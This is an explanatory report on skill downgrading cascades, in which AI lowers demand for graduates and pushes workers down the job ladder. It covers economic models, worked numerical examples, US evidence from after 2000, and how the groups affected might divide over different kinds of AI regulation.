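# Skill downgrading cascades and political coalitions over AI regulation

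## What a skill downgrading cascade is and how it could reach politics

A skill downgrading cascade is a chain of moves down the job ladder that starts among skilled workers and ends among people with much less education. Suppose a bank hires fewer junior analysts. A graduate who wanted one of those jobs takes a clerical job at an insurance office instead. The clerk who would have had that job goes to work in a warehouse or stops looking for work. The bank never employed the clerk and doesn't know that its hiring decision affected her.

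Economists developed the idea of a skill downgrading cascade to explain the United States labour market after 2000. It is now relevant to AI because AI systems do much of the analysis, drafting and coding that employers hire graduates to do. If that lowers demand for graduates, a cascade could follow, and the people affected would have reasons to fight over how governments regulate AI. Some steps in this argument have much better support than others.

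Examples of the upper half of the chain are easy to find. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes Irene Chang, 21, who left Georgia Tech with an engineering degree and applied for entry-level data analyst jobs. By August 2026 she had sent around 450 applications and had about 19 interviews, but no offers. CUNY (2026) describes Amanda Guasto, 26, who has a degree in business and marketing and was serving at a private party in a New York penthouse. Neither story proves that AI was the cause, and neither includes the server whom the caterer would have hired if Guasto had found a marketing job. Reporters can't interview that person because nobody knows who it is, so evidence for a cascade has to come from statistics on whole groups of workers.

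### Tasks, jobs and the people who hold them

Beaudry, Green and Sand (2013) wrote in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* that employment has a "cascading nature". They sorted work into three broad kinds, which most of the later literature also uses in some form. Cognitive tasks are the work of managers, professionals and technicians. Routine tasks are clerical, sales and production work. Manual tasks are labouring, transport and personal service, including home help. The labels are a little misleading, because "routine" covers any work that follows rules closely enough for a machine or computer to take over, including a skilled machinist's.

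This sorting rests on the view that computers make cognitive workers more productive, replace routine workers and leave manual workers mostly alone. AI that writes reports and code casts doubt on the claim about cognitive workers.

Skill downgrading, or bumping down, happens when workers take jobs that need less skill or education than they have. Their skills stay the same. A cascade also requires the downgraded worker to take a job somebody else would have filled. For example, if an insurance office created an extra clerical post and no clerk applied, a graduate who took it would move down without displacing anyone.

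A demand reversal is a fall in employers' demand for cognitive tasks after a long rise. Beaudry and colleagues date one in the United States to about 2000, and explain it with a model in which firms need many skilled people to install a new technology but fewer to run it. Demand for professionals can weaken even while their number holds steady, if more graduates look for that kind of work each year.

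Economists who study graduates call people underemployed if they are overqualified for their jobs. (Elsewhere the word often means working too few hours.) The New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, counts graduates as underemployed if their job typically does not require a college degree, and uses a Labor Department questionnaire to decide which jobs do. In the third quarter of 2026, 42.5% of graduates aged 22 to 27 were underemployed by this definition, while only 5.2% were unemployed, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a FingerLakes1.com report on the bank's figures.

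Estimates of graduate underemployment depend on how researchers judge whether a job requires a degree. Georgetown CEW's *How Many College Graduates Are Really Underemployed?* (2026) puts the range of published estimates at 25% to 52%. The centre's researchers studied graduates aged 22 and 23 who worked full-time all year. They found that 43% were underemployed according to the government's list of the education needed to enter each occupation. The figure fell to 25% when they also allowed for the extra pay that employers give graduates within the same occupation. The lower figure rests on the sensible assumption that an employer who pays a graduate clerk well above the other clerks is probably getting different work from her. A high rate of underemployment does not prove that a cascade is happening, because a cascade also requires the rate to rise and non-graduates to be affected as a result.

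The college wage premium is the gap in pay between workers with and without a degree. Economists usually measure it in log points, the difference between the logarithms of the two wages, so a premium of *g* means graduates earn *e^g* times as much. In the series behind the Economic Policy Institute's *The college wage premium has stagnated in recent years*, the premium was 0.299 in 1979 and 0.519 in 2015, or roughly 35% and 68% more pay. According to an abstract by Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), it fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, or from about 87% to about 78%. Years are best compared within a single series because researchers use different comparison groups. For instance, *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, by Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, compares graduates with people who have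 a high school diploma.

The graduate wage premium is also a poor indicator of a cascade, because it falls only when graduates' pay falls relative to everyone else's. If graduates and clerks both lose a tenth of their pay, the premium stays the same.

### Exposure, displacement and downgrading

Public debate about AI and jobs often fails to distinguish what AI could do, who loses work, and who ends up in a worse job.

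AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, follow the usual test, which Eloundou and colleagues introduced in 2023: a task is exposed if access to an AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system can manage this alone, ½ if it would need extra software, links to the firm's own systems or the ability to handle images, and 0 otherwise. The score for an occupation is the average over its tasks, weighted by the working time each one takes:

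exposure = Σ (share of time on the task × score of the task)

An invented bank analyst spends 40% of her week writing reports, 30% pulling figures from internal databases and 30% in meetings with clients. If AI alone can halve the time she spends on reports, can do the same for the database work only with extra software, and can't do so for the meetings, her exposure is 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × ½ + 0.30 × 0 = 0.55. The ½ is a convention. She would score 0.40 with no credit for software that nobody has built yet, and 0.70 with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues stress that no data can settle which weight is right, and that the choice can determine whether an index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the standard 2023 scores.

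Exposure scores also depend on which AI model does the scoring. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yin and colleagues that applied the 2023 rubric with three newer AI models and got average scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. So whether "most lawyers are exposed" depends partly on the index. Whichever index is used, a score of 0.55 does not mean that 55% of analysts will lose their jobs.

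Displacement is the loss of a job, or of access to one, because demand for that work fell. The analyst's bank might respond to faster reports by closing its junior intake, which would be displacement, or it might order twice as many reports and keep everybody. *The Capability Ladder* (Memari and Rudolph, 2026) therefore defines displacement as the net fall in demand for labour after AI has both replaced people in some tasks and made people more productive.

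Official statistics capture only part of it. The US government's count of displaced workers covers people who lost or left a job because the employer closed or moved, had too little work or abolished the post. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) reports that 3.3 million people lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years. Irene Chang would not be counted, since she had no job to lose. The gap matters for AI in particular because a firm can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. Using US data through June 2026, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, find that occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose employment overall, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell, which is more consistent with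 fewer hires than with more layoffs.

Some displaced people are then downgraded to less skilled work, as when a would-be analyst becomes a clerk. A laid-off analyst whom a rival bank hires as an analyst is displaced but not downgraded. Downgrading can also happen for reasons unrelated to AI, as when a teacher leaves the profession for a shop job.

### The argument in five links

With these terms, the case that AI could change the politics of its own regulation runs as follows:

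1. AI lowers employers' demand for some cognitive work.
2. Skilled workers who would have done that work move down into jobs that need less education.
3. Their arrival pushes less-educated workers further down, or out of work.
4. Both groups change what they want from politics.
5. Organisations and parties turn those wants into rules on AI.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. The cascade may not start, because AI can take over many tasks within a job without eliminating the job. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) raises this possibility. Fortune (2026) goes further and argues that AI has so far rewarded people who were already doing well, including professionals. Demand for analysts might also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as high interest rates. Workers would then still cascade downwards, but AI would not be the cause.

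Instead of moving down, skilled workers can also keep applying for jobs at their level, go back to university, or stay in their occupation for less money. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) presents the last of these as the main concern. Workers who do move down may not displace anyone, because a growing sector can take in newcomers without pushing others out. Some jobs lower on the occupational ladder are also closed to them because they require different training. For example, a business degree does not qualify someone to work as an electrician.

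The fourth link is political. A clerk who loses out to a graduate may blame the graduate, the employer or a bad year, and never think of AI. The closest precedent is the China trade shock, a surge of Chinese imports that hit some American towns much harder than others. Whom the losers blamed has mattered as much as how much they lost. Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026) argues that responses to automation depend on people's career expectations as well as their present job and wage. If that is right, students who fear for their prospects could change their politics before any cascade has begun, and link 4 could happen without links 2 and 3. Lichtenberg (2026), in *42% of America's recent college grads*, connects underemployed graduates with street protests in several countries through "elite overproduction", in which a society turns out more educated people than it has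 places for. Discontent of that kind need not be about AI.

Even a group that knows what it wants from AI policy needs an organisation to press for it. Unions, professional bodies, firms and parties do this, but each has its own aims. Many people at the bottom of a cascade have left the workforce, so unions can no longer organise them at work.

If each of the five links had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain would have a chance of about 17%. The 70% is made up, but a chain of five plausible steps is always less plausible than any one of them. This estimate covers only one route. Voters can also turn against AI without a labour market cascade, over electricity bills, their children's chatbots or fear of the technology itself.

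### Five kinds of rule

"AI regulation" is too coarse a term for the last link, since at least five different kinds of rule are in dispute:

- Frontier safety rules put duties such as testing, audits and incident reports on the developers of the most capable AI models.
- Workplace AI rules limit how employers use AI to replace, monitor or manage staff.
- Preemption is a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. It settles which government decides, and can come with strict federal standards or with hardly any.
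- Limits on data centres restrict where and how companies build the large computing sites that AI runs on, or make them pay for the electricity those sites use.
- Compensation means payments, insurance or retraining for people who lose from the change. It leaves AI itself alone.

A group can favour one AI policy and oppose another. Axios reports that building data centres has put electricians and construction workers in high demand. An electricians' union might therefore oppose a ban on new data centres while backing strict rules on workplace monitoring. An AI company might accept a federal bill that pairs audits with preemption, which would spare it a different law in every state. A state legislator who wants audits might lobby Congress against the same bill because it would void her own state's law. A household whose power bill has gone up may care a great deal about a nearby data centre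 and have no view on safety testing.

Some people who worry about workers favor measures that aren't on the list. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that the best "AI policy" for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position against employers, whatever technology those employers buy.

Congress also treated data centre costs and broader AI regulation separately. In September 2026 the House passed, by a wide margin, a bill that makes state regulators consider charging data centres for the power they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). Broader AI regulation had no vote in sight that month (St. George, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, 2026).

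The two people in the opening example could also want different policies. The graduate might want workplace rules that keep analyst jobs open to humans, because she hopes to move back up. The clerk never wanted to be an analyst and may prefer a retraining grant, or a rule against requiring degrees for clerical jobs, which would not regulate AI.

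## How a fall in demand for skilled work pushes workers down the job ladder

Economists have two main explanations for how a fall in demand for graduates affects people who never went to college. Beaudry, Green and Sand focus on what workers are good at. When pay for analytical work falls, the weakest analysts can earn more as clerks, which leaves fewer clerical jobs for everybody else. Barnichon and Zylberberg (2014), in *Under-Employment and the Trickle-Down of Unemployment*, focus on how employers hire. An employer with two applicants takes the more skilled one, so graduates can avoid competing with each other by applying for less skilled jobs. The two explanations are compatible, but they differ considerably on how much workers lose by moving down.

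### Building a technology and then running it

Beaudry and colleagues begin with the people who install a new technology. A firm that adopts computers needs staff to choose systems, redesign procedures and reorganise departments. What these people produce lasts for years, so the model treats it as a stock, organisational capital, which cognitive work builds up and time wears down:

dΩ/dt = L − δΩ

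Here Ω is the stock of organisational capital, L is the cognitive work the firm hires, and δ is the share of the stock that wears out each year.

A hypothetical firm has 100 units of organisational capital, a tenth of which wears out every year, so upkeep needs 10 units of cognitive work a year. The firm doubles the stock over five years by adding 20 units a year. In the first year it needs 30 units of work, 20 to add to the stock and 10 for upkeep. By the fifth year it needs 38, because the larger stock needs more upkeep. In the sixth year the stock is complete and the firm needs only 20, all for upkeep. Its demand for cognitive work has almost halved, although the technology works as planned and the firm still uses twice as much cognitive work as before the expansion. If the stock wore out more slowly, a larger share of the increase in demand would be temporary.

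In the model, all firms learn at the same time that a better technology will arrive on a known date. They start building organisational capital before then, and their demand for cognitive work peaks on that date and then declines. This capital also replaces routine labour, so demand for clerks and production workers falls during the boom and keeps falling afterwards.

Standard models of skill-biased technology treat cognitive work as an input that firms use up in current production. In those models, a better technology raises demand for skilled workers and keeps it high. Beaudry and colleagues' main change is to let cognitive work accumulate, which is enough to produce a bust in that demand.

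They also say that their explanation is not the only one that fits. A new technology that replaced most cognitive tasks would also reduce demand for them, and AI could be such a technology. The cause of a fall in demand matters for forecasting how long it will last, but it matters much less for the effects further down the ladder, which depend on the price of cognitive work falling.

### Who moves when the price falls

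The model has graduates, non-graduates and employers. Each worker can do cognitive work, do routine work or stay at home, where their time is worth a fixed amount A. Cognitive work sells at a price *p* per unit and routine work at a price *r*.

Graduates' ranks run from 0, the best at cognitive work, to 1, the worst. A graduate at rank *x* produces *h(x)* units of cognitive work, which falls as *x* rises. A non-graduate at the same rank produces only *b* × *h(x)*, where *b* is less than 1. In routine work, every non-graduate produces one unit and every graduate produces 1 + α, whatever their rank. Beaudry and colleagues suggest that graduates might have the small advantage α just because they are more likely to turn up on time, rather than because they work faster.

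Everyone takes the work that pays them most, so two conditions sort the whole workforce:

- for graduates, *p* × *h(G)* = (1 + α) × *r*
- for non-graduates, *p* × *b* × *h(N)* = *r*

Cognitive work is worth doing only for graduates ranked *G* or better and non-graduates ranked *N* or better. If *p* falls, both cutoffs move towards the top of the ranking, and the people between the old and new cutoffs leave cognitive work.

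The price of routine work can't fall below A, because people would then rather stay at home. Beaudry and colleagues study the case where the price is at that floor, so the number of routine jobs depends only on how much routine work employers want. Graduates earn more in those jobs than they could at home, so they always take them. Non-graduates are indifferent between routine work and staying at home, and in the model they get whatever routine work is left.

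In Propositions 2 and 3 of the paper, employment and average pay rise during the boom, and a larger share of both graduates and non-graduates do cognitive work. Workers moving into cognitive jobs leave openings in routine ones, which draw in people who had been at home. During the bust, employment falls in both cognitive and routine work, and a smaller share of each education group does cognitive work. Non-graduates also lose routine jobs, and more of them end up out of work.

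An example with 100 people shows the size of these movements. Let there be 40 graduates and 60 non-graduates. Set A = 1, α = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, and let productivity fall with rank as *h(x)* = *x*^(−1/2). Employers want 60 units of routine work throughout. With the routine price at A, the cutoffs are:

- *G* = (*p* / 1.2)²
- *N* = (0.4 × *p*)²

When *p* is 1.0, *G* is 0.694, so 27.8 of the 40 graduates do cognitive work. The other 12.2 do routine work and supply 14.7 units of it. *N* is 0.16, so 9.6 non-graduates do cognitive work. Employers need another 45.3 units of routine work, which takes 45.3 non-graduates. The remaining 5.1 non-graduates are out of work. The price of cognitive work then falls to 0.9.

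| | Price 1.0 | Price 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in cognitive work | 27.8 | 22.5 |
| Graduates in routine work | 12.2 | 17.5 |
| Non-graduates in cognitive work | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Non-graduates in routine work | 45.3 | 39.0 |
| Non-graduates out of work | 5.1 | 13.2 |

About 5.3 graduates move down to routine jobs. Since each does the work of 1.2 non-graduates, they displace 6.3 non-graduates. Another 1.8 non-graduates leave cognitive work and find no routine jobs free. In total, 8.2 more people are out of work, all of them non-graduates, even though only 16% of non-graduates did cognitive work before the price fell, compared with 69% of graduates.

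(The 2013 working paper later prints a closed form for the non-graduate cutoff that divides by an extra 1 + α. That doesn't follow from the paper's own sorting condition, and the formula it gives for the total supply of cognitive work agrees with the version used here. The extra term would put 6.7 non-graduates in cognitive work at the start instead of 9.6.)

The example holds demand for routine work at 60 units. In the paper, that demand keeps falling during the bust because organisational capital keeps replacing clerks. If it fell to 57 units in the example, three more non-graduates would be out of work.

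Wage statistics would show little of this. Employment in the example falls by nearly 9%, but average pay among those still employed falls by less than 3%, partly because most of those who leave work were the lowest paid. Average pay within each group, such as graduates in cognitive work, doesn't change, because the least productive members leave as the price of their work drops.

The model predicts who moves down the ladder better than it predicts how much they lose. The graduates who step down were earning between 1.20 and 1.33 and now earn 1.20. Non-graduates who lose routine jobs lose nothing in the model, because it assumes an hour at home is worth exactly what the job paid. Most people who have lost a job would say they were worse off.

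### Why employers pick the graduate

Barnichon and Zylberberg used US survey data from 1980 to 2012 and found that graduates in jobs needing only a high school education earned about 30% less than other graduates, even after controlling for age, sex, state and previous occupation. Only about 1.6% of these graduates left such jobs each month, either for a better occupation or for unemployment, which implies a typical stay of about five years.

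It is not obvious why a graduate would take a 35% pay cut to do low-skill work. Barnichon and Zylberberg show that finding a low-skill job takes about as long, on average, as finding one that needs a degree. They also calculate that, in a standard model where every applicant has the same chance of being hired, a graduate with a 30% chance each month of finding low-skill work would accept the pay cut only if the monthly chance of finding graduate work were about 4%. That means searching for around two years, whereas unemployment had lasted 17 weeks on average over the previous 40 years.

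In one model, graduates have a much better chance than other people of getting a low-skill job. Each worker makes one application, and some vacancies attract several applicants by chance. The employer then hires the most productive of them.

If there is one clerk looking for work per clerical vacancy and no graduates apply, a clerk's chance of being hired is about 63%. If one graduate then applies for every five vacancies and employers prefer graduates, the graduates are hired about 91% of the time, since they compete only with each other, and the clerks' chance falls to about 52%. Part of that fall would happen even if employers picked at random, because more people would be chasing the same jobs, and everyone's chance would be about 58%. The preference for graduates therefore roughly doubles the fall in the clerks' chance, and it gives graduates a reason to apply.

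Ranking also affects pay. When two equally good applicants compete, each underbids the other and the employer keeps most of the gain. A lone graduate competing with clerks can ask for the difference between what she would produce and what they would. This fits the finding that graduates earn about 15% more than less-educated colleagues in the same occupation. It also means that the first few graduates to move down gain the most from doing so.

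Barnichon and Zylberberg describe a skilled worker, Albert, whose job market is doing fairly well, and a less skilled worker, Bob, whose market is crowded. Albert can take a job in Bob's market for a very small gain, but doing so harms Bob a lot. Nothing in the hiring process makes Albert take that harm into account, so in their model skilled workers move down to less skilled jobs more often than would be best for total output.

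Clerks' losses can be smaller because employers post more clerical vacancies when graduates enter the market and make those vacancies more profitable to fill. In the full version of the model, clerks' expected income falls as the first graduates arrive, but it can rise again once graduates make up a large part of the pool. A fall in demand for skilled work can therefore leave clerks only slightly worse off, or even better off. A downturn in the clerical market, by contrast, does not affect graduates' incomes. In an illustrative simulation, the option of stepping down made skilled workers' expected income about 20% less volatile and less skilled workers' about 15% more volatile.

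The published version, *Underemployment and the Trickle-Down of Unemployment* (2019), keeps the ranking mechanism and applies it to recessions, when underemployment and the pay cut that comes with it get worse. Recessions also reduce demand for clerks. If AI reduced demand mainly for graduates, clerical vacancies would hold up better than in a recession, so stepping down would be more attractive and more graduates would probably do it.

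Field experiments moderately support the idea that employers rank more qualified applicants above less qualified ones. Barnichon and Zylberberg reanalysed an American experiment that sent made-up résumés to real vacancies, and found that stronger résumés got 35% more callbacks for the same job. Verhaest, Bogaert and colleagues tested education alone in *Do Employers Prefer Overqualified Graduates?* They sent two applications to each of 512 Belgian vacancies that asked for a bachelor's degree, one from a bachelor's graduate and one from a master's graduate. Employers invited 20.5% of the master's graduates and 17.2% of the bachelor's graduates to interview, a relative gap of 19%.

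The detailed results support the theory less well. Where the advertisement didn't mention master's graduates, employers treated master's and bachelor's graduates equally. The preference for master's graduates was also strongest in occupations short of applicants, where hiring them does little to displace anyone else. Verhaest and colleagues had expected the opposite. They also note two American field experiments in which some college education short of a bachelor's degree brought no extra callbacks. Employers probably rank applicants by education, though less consistently than the model assumes.

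Waiting for the right job can hurt a graduate's chances of being hired. *Unemployment or overeducation* tested this by sending employers applications from three kinds of candidate: a recent graduate, one who had spent a year unemployed, and one who had spent the year in a job below his level. Employers penalized the year of unemployment more than the year in a lower-level job, which did no harm in applications for temporary posts. A graduate who expects a long search therefore has a reason to take a lower-level job early.

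### What stops or redirects a cascade

Some employers reject applicants they consider overqualified. The World Economic Forum's *Being overqualified for a job impacts women and men differently* (2022) summarises research in which recruiters were less likely to hire overqualified men, whom they saw as too good for the role, but saw the same qualifications in women as a sign of commitment. If that pattern is general, women with degrees will find it easier than similarly qualified men to move into less skilled jobs.

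How far down the ladder workers apply also affects their chances. Shen and Kuhn, in *Do Chinese Employers Avoid Hiring Overqualified Workers?*, studied applications on a Chinese job site. University graduates did no worse when they applied for jobs that asked for a college education, which in China is a lower qualification. College graduates did worse when they applied for jobs that asked for technical school, three years of education below their own. A cascade may therefore run in short steps, with each worker losing out to someone only slightly better educated.

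If routine employers in the 100-person example turn away every additional graduate, the original loss remains. Firms now want about 77 units of cognitive work, down from about 86. Graduates who can't become clerks accept less to stay in cognitive work, which lowers its price to about 0.78. Some then give up, leaving 3.5 graduates out of work, along with 8.8 non-graduates instead of 13.2. The total out of work falls only from 13.2 to 12.3, and graduates bear more of the loss.

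**Licences.** A licence has a similar effect in a particular occupation. A laid-off analyst can't work as a nurse without years of training, even if a hospital wants to hire her. This shelters licensed occupations from competition, and the people they keep out crowd into work that is open to anyone, such as jobs in offices, shops, restaurants and warehouses. Widespread licensing could therefore make the cascade smaller overall but worse for shop assistants.

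In the Beaudry model, displaced people end up out of work because the wage for routine work can't fall. If it could, employers would hire some of the newcomers at lower pay, and the cascade would reduce pay for all routine workers. The value of time at home sets the wage floor in the model, but a minimum wage or a union contract would have the same effect. Beaudry and colleagues consider the case in which routine jobs pay above the market rate, perhaps because of unions. People who lose those jobs and move into manual work are then clearly worse off, and the wage for manual work should fall by more than the wage for routine work.

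Wage floors can also make employers rely more on ranking applicants by qualification. Verhaest and colleagues cite older theory in which employers do this when applicants are plentiful and wages can't adjust. A clerk who can't offer to work for less has one fewer way to compete with a graduate. A wage floor protects the pay of those who keep their jobs and probably makes it harder for displaced people to find new ones.

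Growing demand for other kinds of work could absorb displaced workers. In the 100-person example, employers would need about 8 more units of routine work, an increase of roughly 14%, to return the number of people out of work to its starting level. Manual work could also take people in. When Beaudry and colleagues add it to their account, manual employment rises during the bust while pay for manual work falls, because people take these jobs for lack of anything better. If growing demand were drawing them in, pay would rise. Pay therefore helps distinguish a healthy expansion of care or delivery work from growth caused by workers being pushed down the job ladder.

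AI could also create some new demand for skilled work. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points to data centres, energy projects and related services, which create skilled jobs that can pay more than the ones automation removes. It also notes that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting earnings losses, and that there is little evidence yet that AI will be different.

How far demand for human workers falls depends on how customers respond to prices. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a labour market in which AI systems apply for vacancies alongside humans. When demand for firms' products barely responds to price, AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points. When demand responds strongly, the increase is close to zero, because lower costs let firms sell more, expand, and hire people too. For the same reason, a wider price gap between AI and human workers reduces displacement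 in this model. As the price of AI approaches that of a human worker, firms stop dismissing people and all of the displacement comes through hiring. That would put the burden on people looking for work, such as new graduates.

### Competition from below

In the cases described so far, skilled workers move down because employers want less of their work. AI could also help other people move up. A paralegal with a good AI system can draft documents that used to need a lawyer, and a nurse practitioner can take on parts of a diagnosis.

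Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, estimate how many more workers would qualify for each occupation if they had a capable AI assistant. They had GPT-5.2 rate how much expertise each of 19,265 work tasks requires with and without the assistant. They then removed tasks that AI could do almost entirely by itself and converted the ratings for the rest into months of training. They estimate that the pool of qualified people for the average occupation grows by 11% of the whole workforce.

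This measure differs from AI exposure. University teaching assistants and aerospace engineers have similar shares of tasks that AI could automate. But AI takes over demanding tasks such as grading from teaching assistants, so the pool of people who could do their job grows by nearly 30% of the workforce. For engineers, it takes over paperwork and leaves the harder tasks, so the pool hardly changes.

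Whether pay rises or falls in an occupation then depends on a race between productivity and scarcity. Hosseini and Lichtinger give a first approximation, which simplifies to:

change in log pay ≈ [(σ − 1) × time saved − newcomers] / (σ + ε)

"Time saved" is the share of working time that AI saves, and "newcomers" is the number of newly qualified entrants as a share of people already in the occupation. σ measures how readily customers switch between the output of different occupations, and ε measures how strongly workers respond to pay. Hosseini and Lichtinger set σ at 5, so a 10% saving in time raises pay unless newcomers add more than 40% to the occupation's workforce.

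When Hosseini and Lichtinger model AI as only lowering entry barriers, the result is close to a cascade in reverse. People leave low-paid work for better jobs, so pay rises at the bottom, where fewer workers remain, and falls in the upper middle. In a version that includes the cost of changing occupation, the number of lawyers eventually more than doubles and their pay falls by 17%. The number of people who move goods and materials by hand falls by 23%, and their pay rises by 5%. Adding productivity gains to the simpler version slightly widens the overall gap between high-paid and low-paid occupations, because AI saves the most time in well-paid work.

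Some outside evidence supports the mechanism. A study of Brazilian software records found that AI used in production raised the employment of young and low-skilled workers by letting them do complex tasks that had required expertise. The forecasts are less secure because they rest on an AI model's estimates of how much easier AI makes each task, which are hard to check.

The main model also leaves out displacement. When an appendix adds it, its effect on inequality ranges from a strong increase to a decrease, depending on quantities that nobody has measured well. This is a serious gap for studying cascades, because lower barriers and weaker demand could easily occur together.

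The 100-person example illustrates how the two might interact. Suppose AI makes non-graduates more productive in cognitive work, raising *b* from 0.4 to 0.6. If the price of cognitive work stays at 0.9, which assumes that firms will buy whatever people supply at that price, the number of non-graduates in cognitive work rises to 17.5, and 3.5 are out of work, fewer than before the price fell. If firms instead want no more than the 77 units they were already buying, the extra competition drives the price down to about 0.70. More than 26 of the 40 graduates end up in routine jobs, and 20.8 non-graduates are out of work. A few non-graduates move up, but more lose their jobs to graduates whom the competition pushed down.

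The same improvement in AI can almost eliminate the cascade or make it much worse, depending on how much more cognitive work firms buy when it gets cheaper. Neither extreme is likely. Demand for some kinds of cognitive work, such as software, may respond strongly to price, while demand for others, such as statutory audits, probably responds much less.

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, people take years to retrain and change occupation, so about half of the long-run narrowing of pay gaps happens within five years and 80% within nine. But a firm can stop hiring junior analysts in a single quarter. If AI both helps clerks move into better jobs and reduces hiring of graduates, graduates may start moving down the job ladder some years before many clerks have moved up.

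## Whether demand for cognitive skill reversed after 2000

The best-studied candidate for a real cascade is the United States around 2000. Beaudry and colleagues argue that employers' demand for cognitive work began to fall then, and that a degree became less a route into management and more a way of "beating out less educated workers for the Barista or clerical job". Autor (2018), in *Comment on "Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium"*, finds that demand for graduates never fell but grew more slowly from about 1992, and that a later surge of new graduates held down graduates' pay. The difference matters for clerks, who would be hurt more by a fall in demand than by extra graduates.

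### Jobs, tasks and pay after 2000

Beaudry and colleagues used 1979 to 2011 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. The employment rate of people aged 18 to 64 rose through the 1980s and 1990s, began falling around 2000, and was close to its 1980 level by 2010. High school graduates had been catching up with college graduates in employment before 2000 but fell further behind afterwards.

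The share of people in cognitive jobs rose until about 2000 and then stayed flat for a decade. The flat share looks like a reversal in demand once one allows for education. The population included more graduates each year, and graduates are more likely to hold cognitive jobs, so the share should have kept rising if demand had kept up.

The economists reweighted the survey to hold education, age and sex constant. If women in their forties with degrees made up 2% of the population in the base year and 3% in a later year, each counts as two-thirds of a person in the later year. The gap between the actual and reweighted shares of people in cognitive jobs is an estimate of how much the supply of qualified people grew. Before 2000, cognitive employment grew faster than this supply. Afterwards, supply kept growing at much the same pace but cognitive employment stalled. With supply subtracted, the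 share of people in cognitive jobs falls after 2000, apart from a recovery during the boom of 2003 to 2006.

Beaudry and colleagues' method assumes that a degree prepares people equally well for professional work in every year. If colleges expanded by admitting people who were less likely to become professionals, the method overstates the supply of cognitive skill and therefore the fall in demand for it. They estimated supply again from differences between states and got similar results, which is reassuring, but estimates for the states whose colleges expanded fastest may have the same problem.

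They also ranked occupations by their average pay in 1980. The best-paid occupations gained share in the 1980s and 1990s, and the reweighted survey data show them losing it in the 2000s. The pattern was already present between 2000 and 2007, so the financial crisis didn't create it.

Evidence that workers moved down to less skilled jobs comes from scoring each occupation for its cognitive, routine and manual content, using a US government catalogue of jobs, and averaging the scores over the jobs each education group holds. The cognitive index for college graduates rose from the early 1980s until about 2000 and then fell. Their routine index began to rise in the 2000s, and their manual index reached its highest level since 1980. High school graduates meanwhile did less routine work and more manual work.

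A cascade would produce this pattern, but the evidence is stronger for graduates than for less educated workers. High-school-educated workers were already leaving routine work before 2000, as automation replaced clerks and machine operators. Beaudry and colleagues find that the shift towards low-paid occupations sped up in the 2000s, which is consistent with both competition from graduates and faster automation.

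The survey also adopted a new list of occupation codes in 2003, and the share of graduates in routine jobs jumped that year. Some of the jump probably comes from the new codes. The upward trend continues after 2003, when the codes are consistent, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

Pay is harder to reconcile with a fall in demand for cognitive work, which should have lowered it. Average real pay in cognitive occupations instead rose by 6% between 2000 and 2010. Allowing for workers' education, age and sex cuts the rise to about 2%. Even that may overstate the rise in pay for the same work, because less able people may have left these occupations.

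Beaudry and colleagues followed earnings between the 80th and 90th percentiles of all young graduates, counting those without jobs as having no pay. Most people in that range had cognitive jobs, so if the mix of ability among young graduates stayed the same, their pay tracks the price of cognitive work. By this measure, the price fell by about 2% in the 2000s. A similar calculation for young high school workers lower in the distribution shows that the price of manual work fell by about 8%.

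Manual employment grew while manual pay fell, as the theory predicts. But manual pay fell four times as much as cognitive pay, which is hard for the theory to explain because it gives graduates less reason to move down. Beaudry and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that unions or other barriers kept routine pay up. Barnichon and Zylberberg's hiring model may also help, since graduates in it move down for a better chance of being hired. The 2% fall in cognitive pay is also small for such an indirect measure, and pay for graduates over 35 at the very top didn't fall.

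Beaudry and colleagues estimated that the employment rate would have been at most about 5% higher without the reversal. This upper bound assumes that cognitive jobs would otherwise have kept growing at their pre-2000 pace, and that each person who missed out on one pushed exactly one other person out of work. Their data are also consistent with a model with separate causes before and after 2000.

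### A slowdown that began in 1992

Autor starts from the college wage premium and asks what combination of supply and demand would produce it. He uses a standard model with two kinds of worker, college and non-college:

ln(*w*_H / *w*_L) = *D* − (1/σ) × ln(*H* / *L*)

The left side is the log of the premium. *H*/*L* is college labour relative to other labour, and *D* is relative demand, which rises when technology makes graduates more productive compared with other workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other. The premium rises with relative demand and falls with relative supply, and supply matters less when the two kinds of worker are easier to swap.

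Using data for 1963 to 1992, Autor estimated the elasticity of substitution between college graduates and other workers at about 1.59, so a 10% increase in the relative supply of graduates lowers their wage premium by roughly 6%. The premium rose, fell and rose again over that period, but the relative demand for graduates implied by the model grew at a nearly constant 2.80 log points a year. After 1992, demand growth slowed to 1.84 log points a year.

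The table applies these figures to four periods. Its values are in log points a year, and the last column is demand growth minus 0.63 times supply growth.

| Period | Growth in relative supply | Growth in relative demand | Implied change in premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1982 | 4.31 | 2.80 | +0.1 |
| 1982–1992 | 1.79 | 2.80 | +1.7 |
| 1992–2004 | 1.79 | 1.84 | +0.7 |
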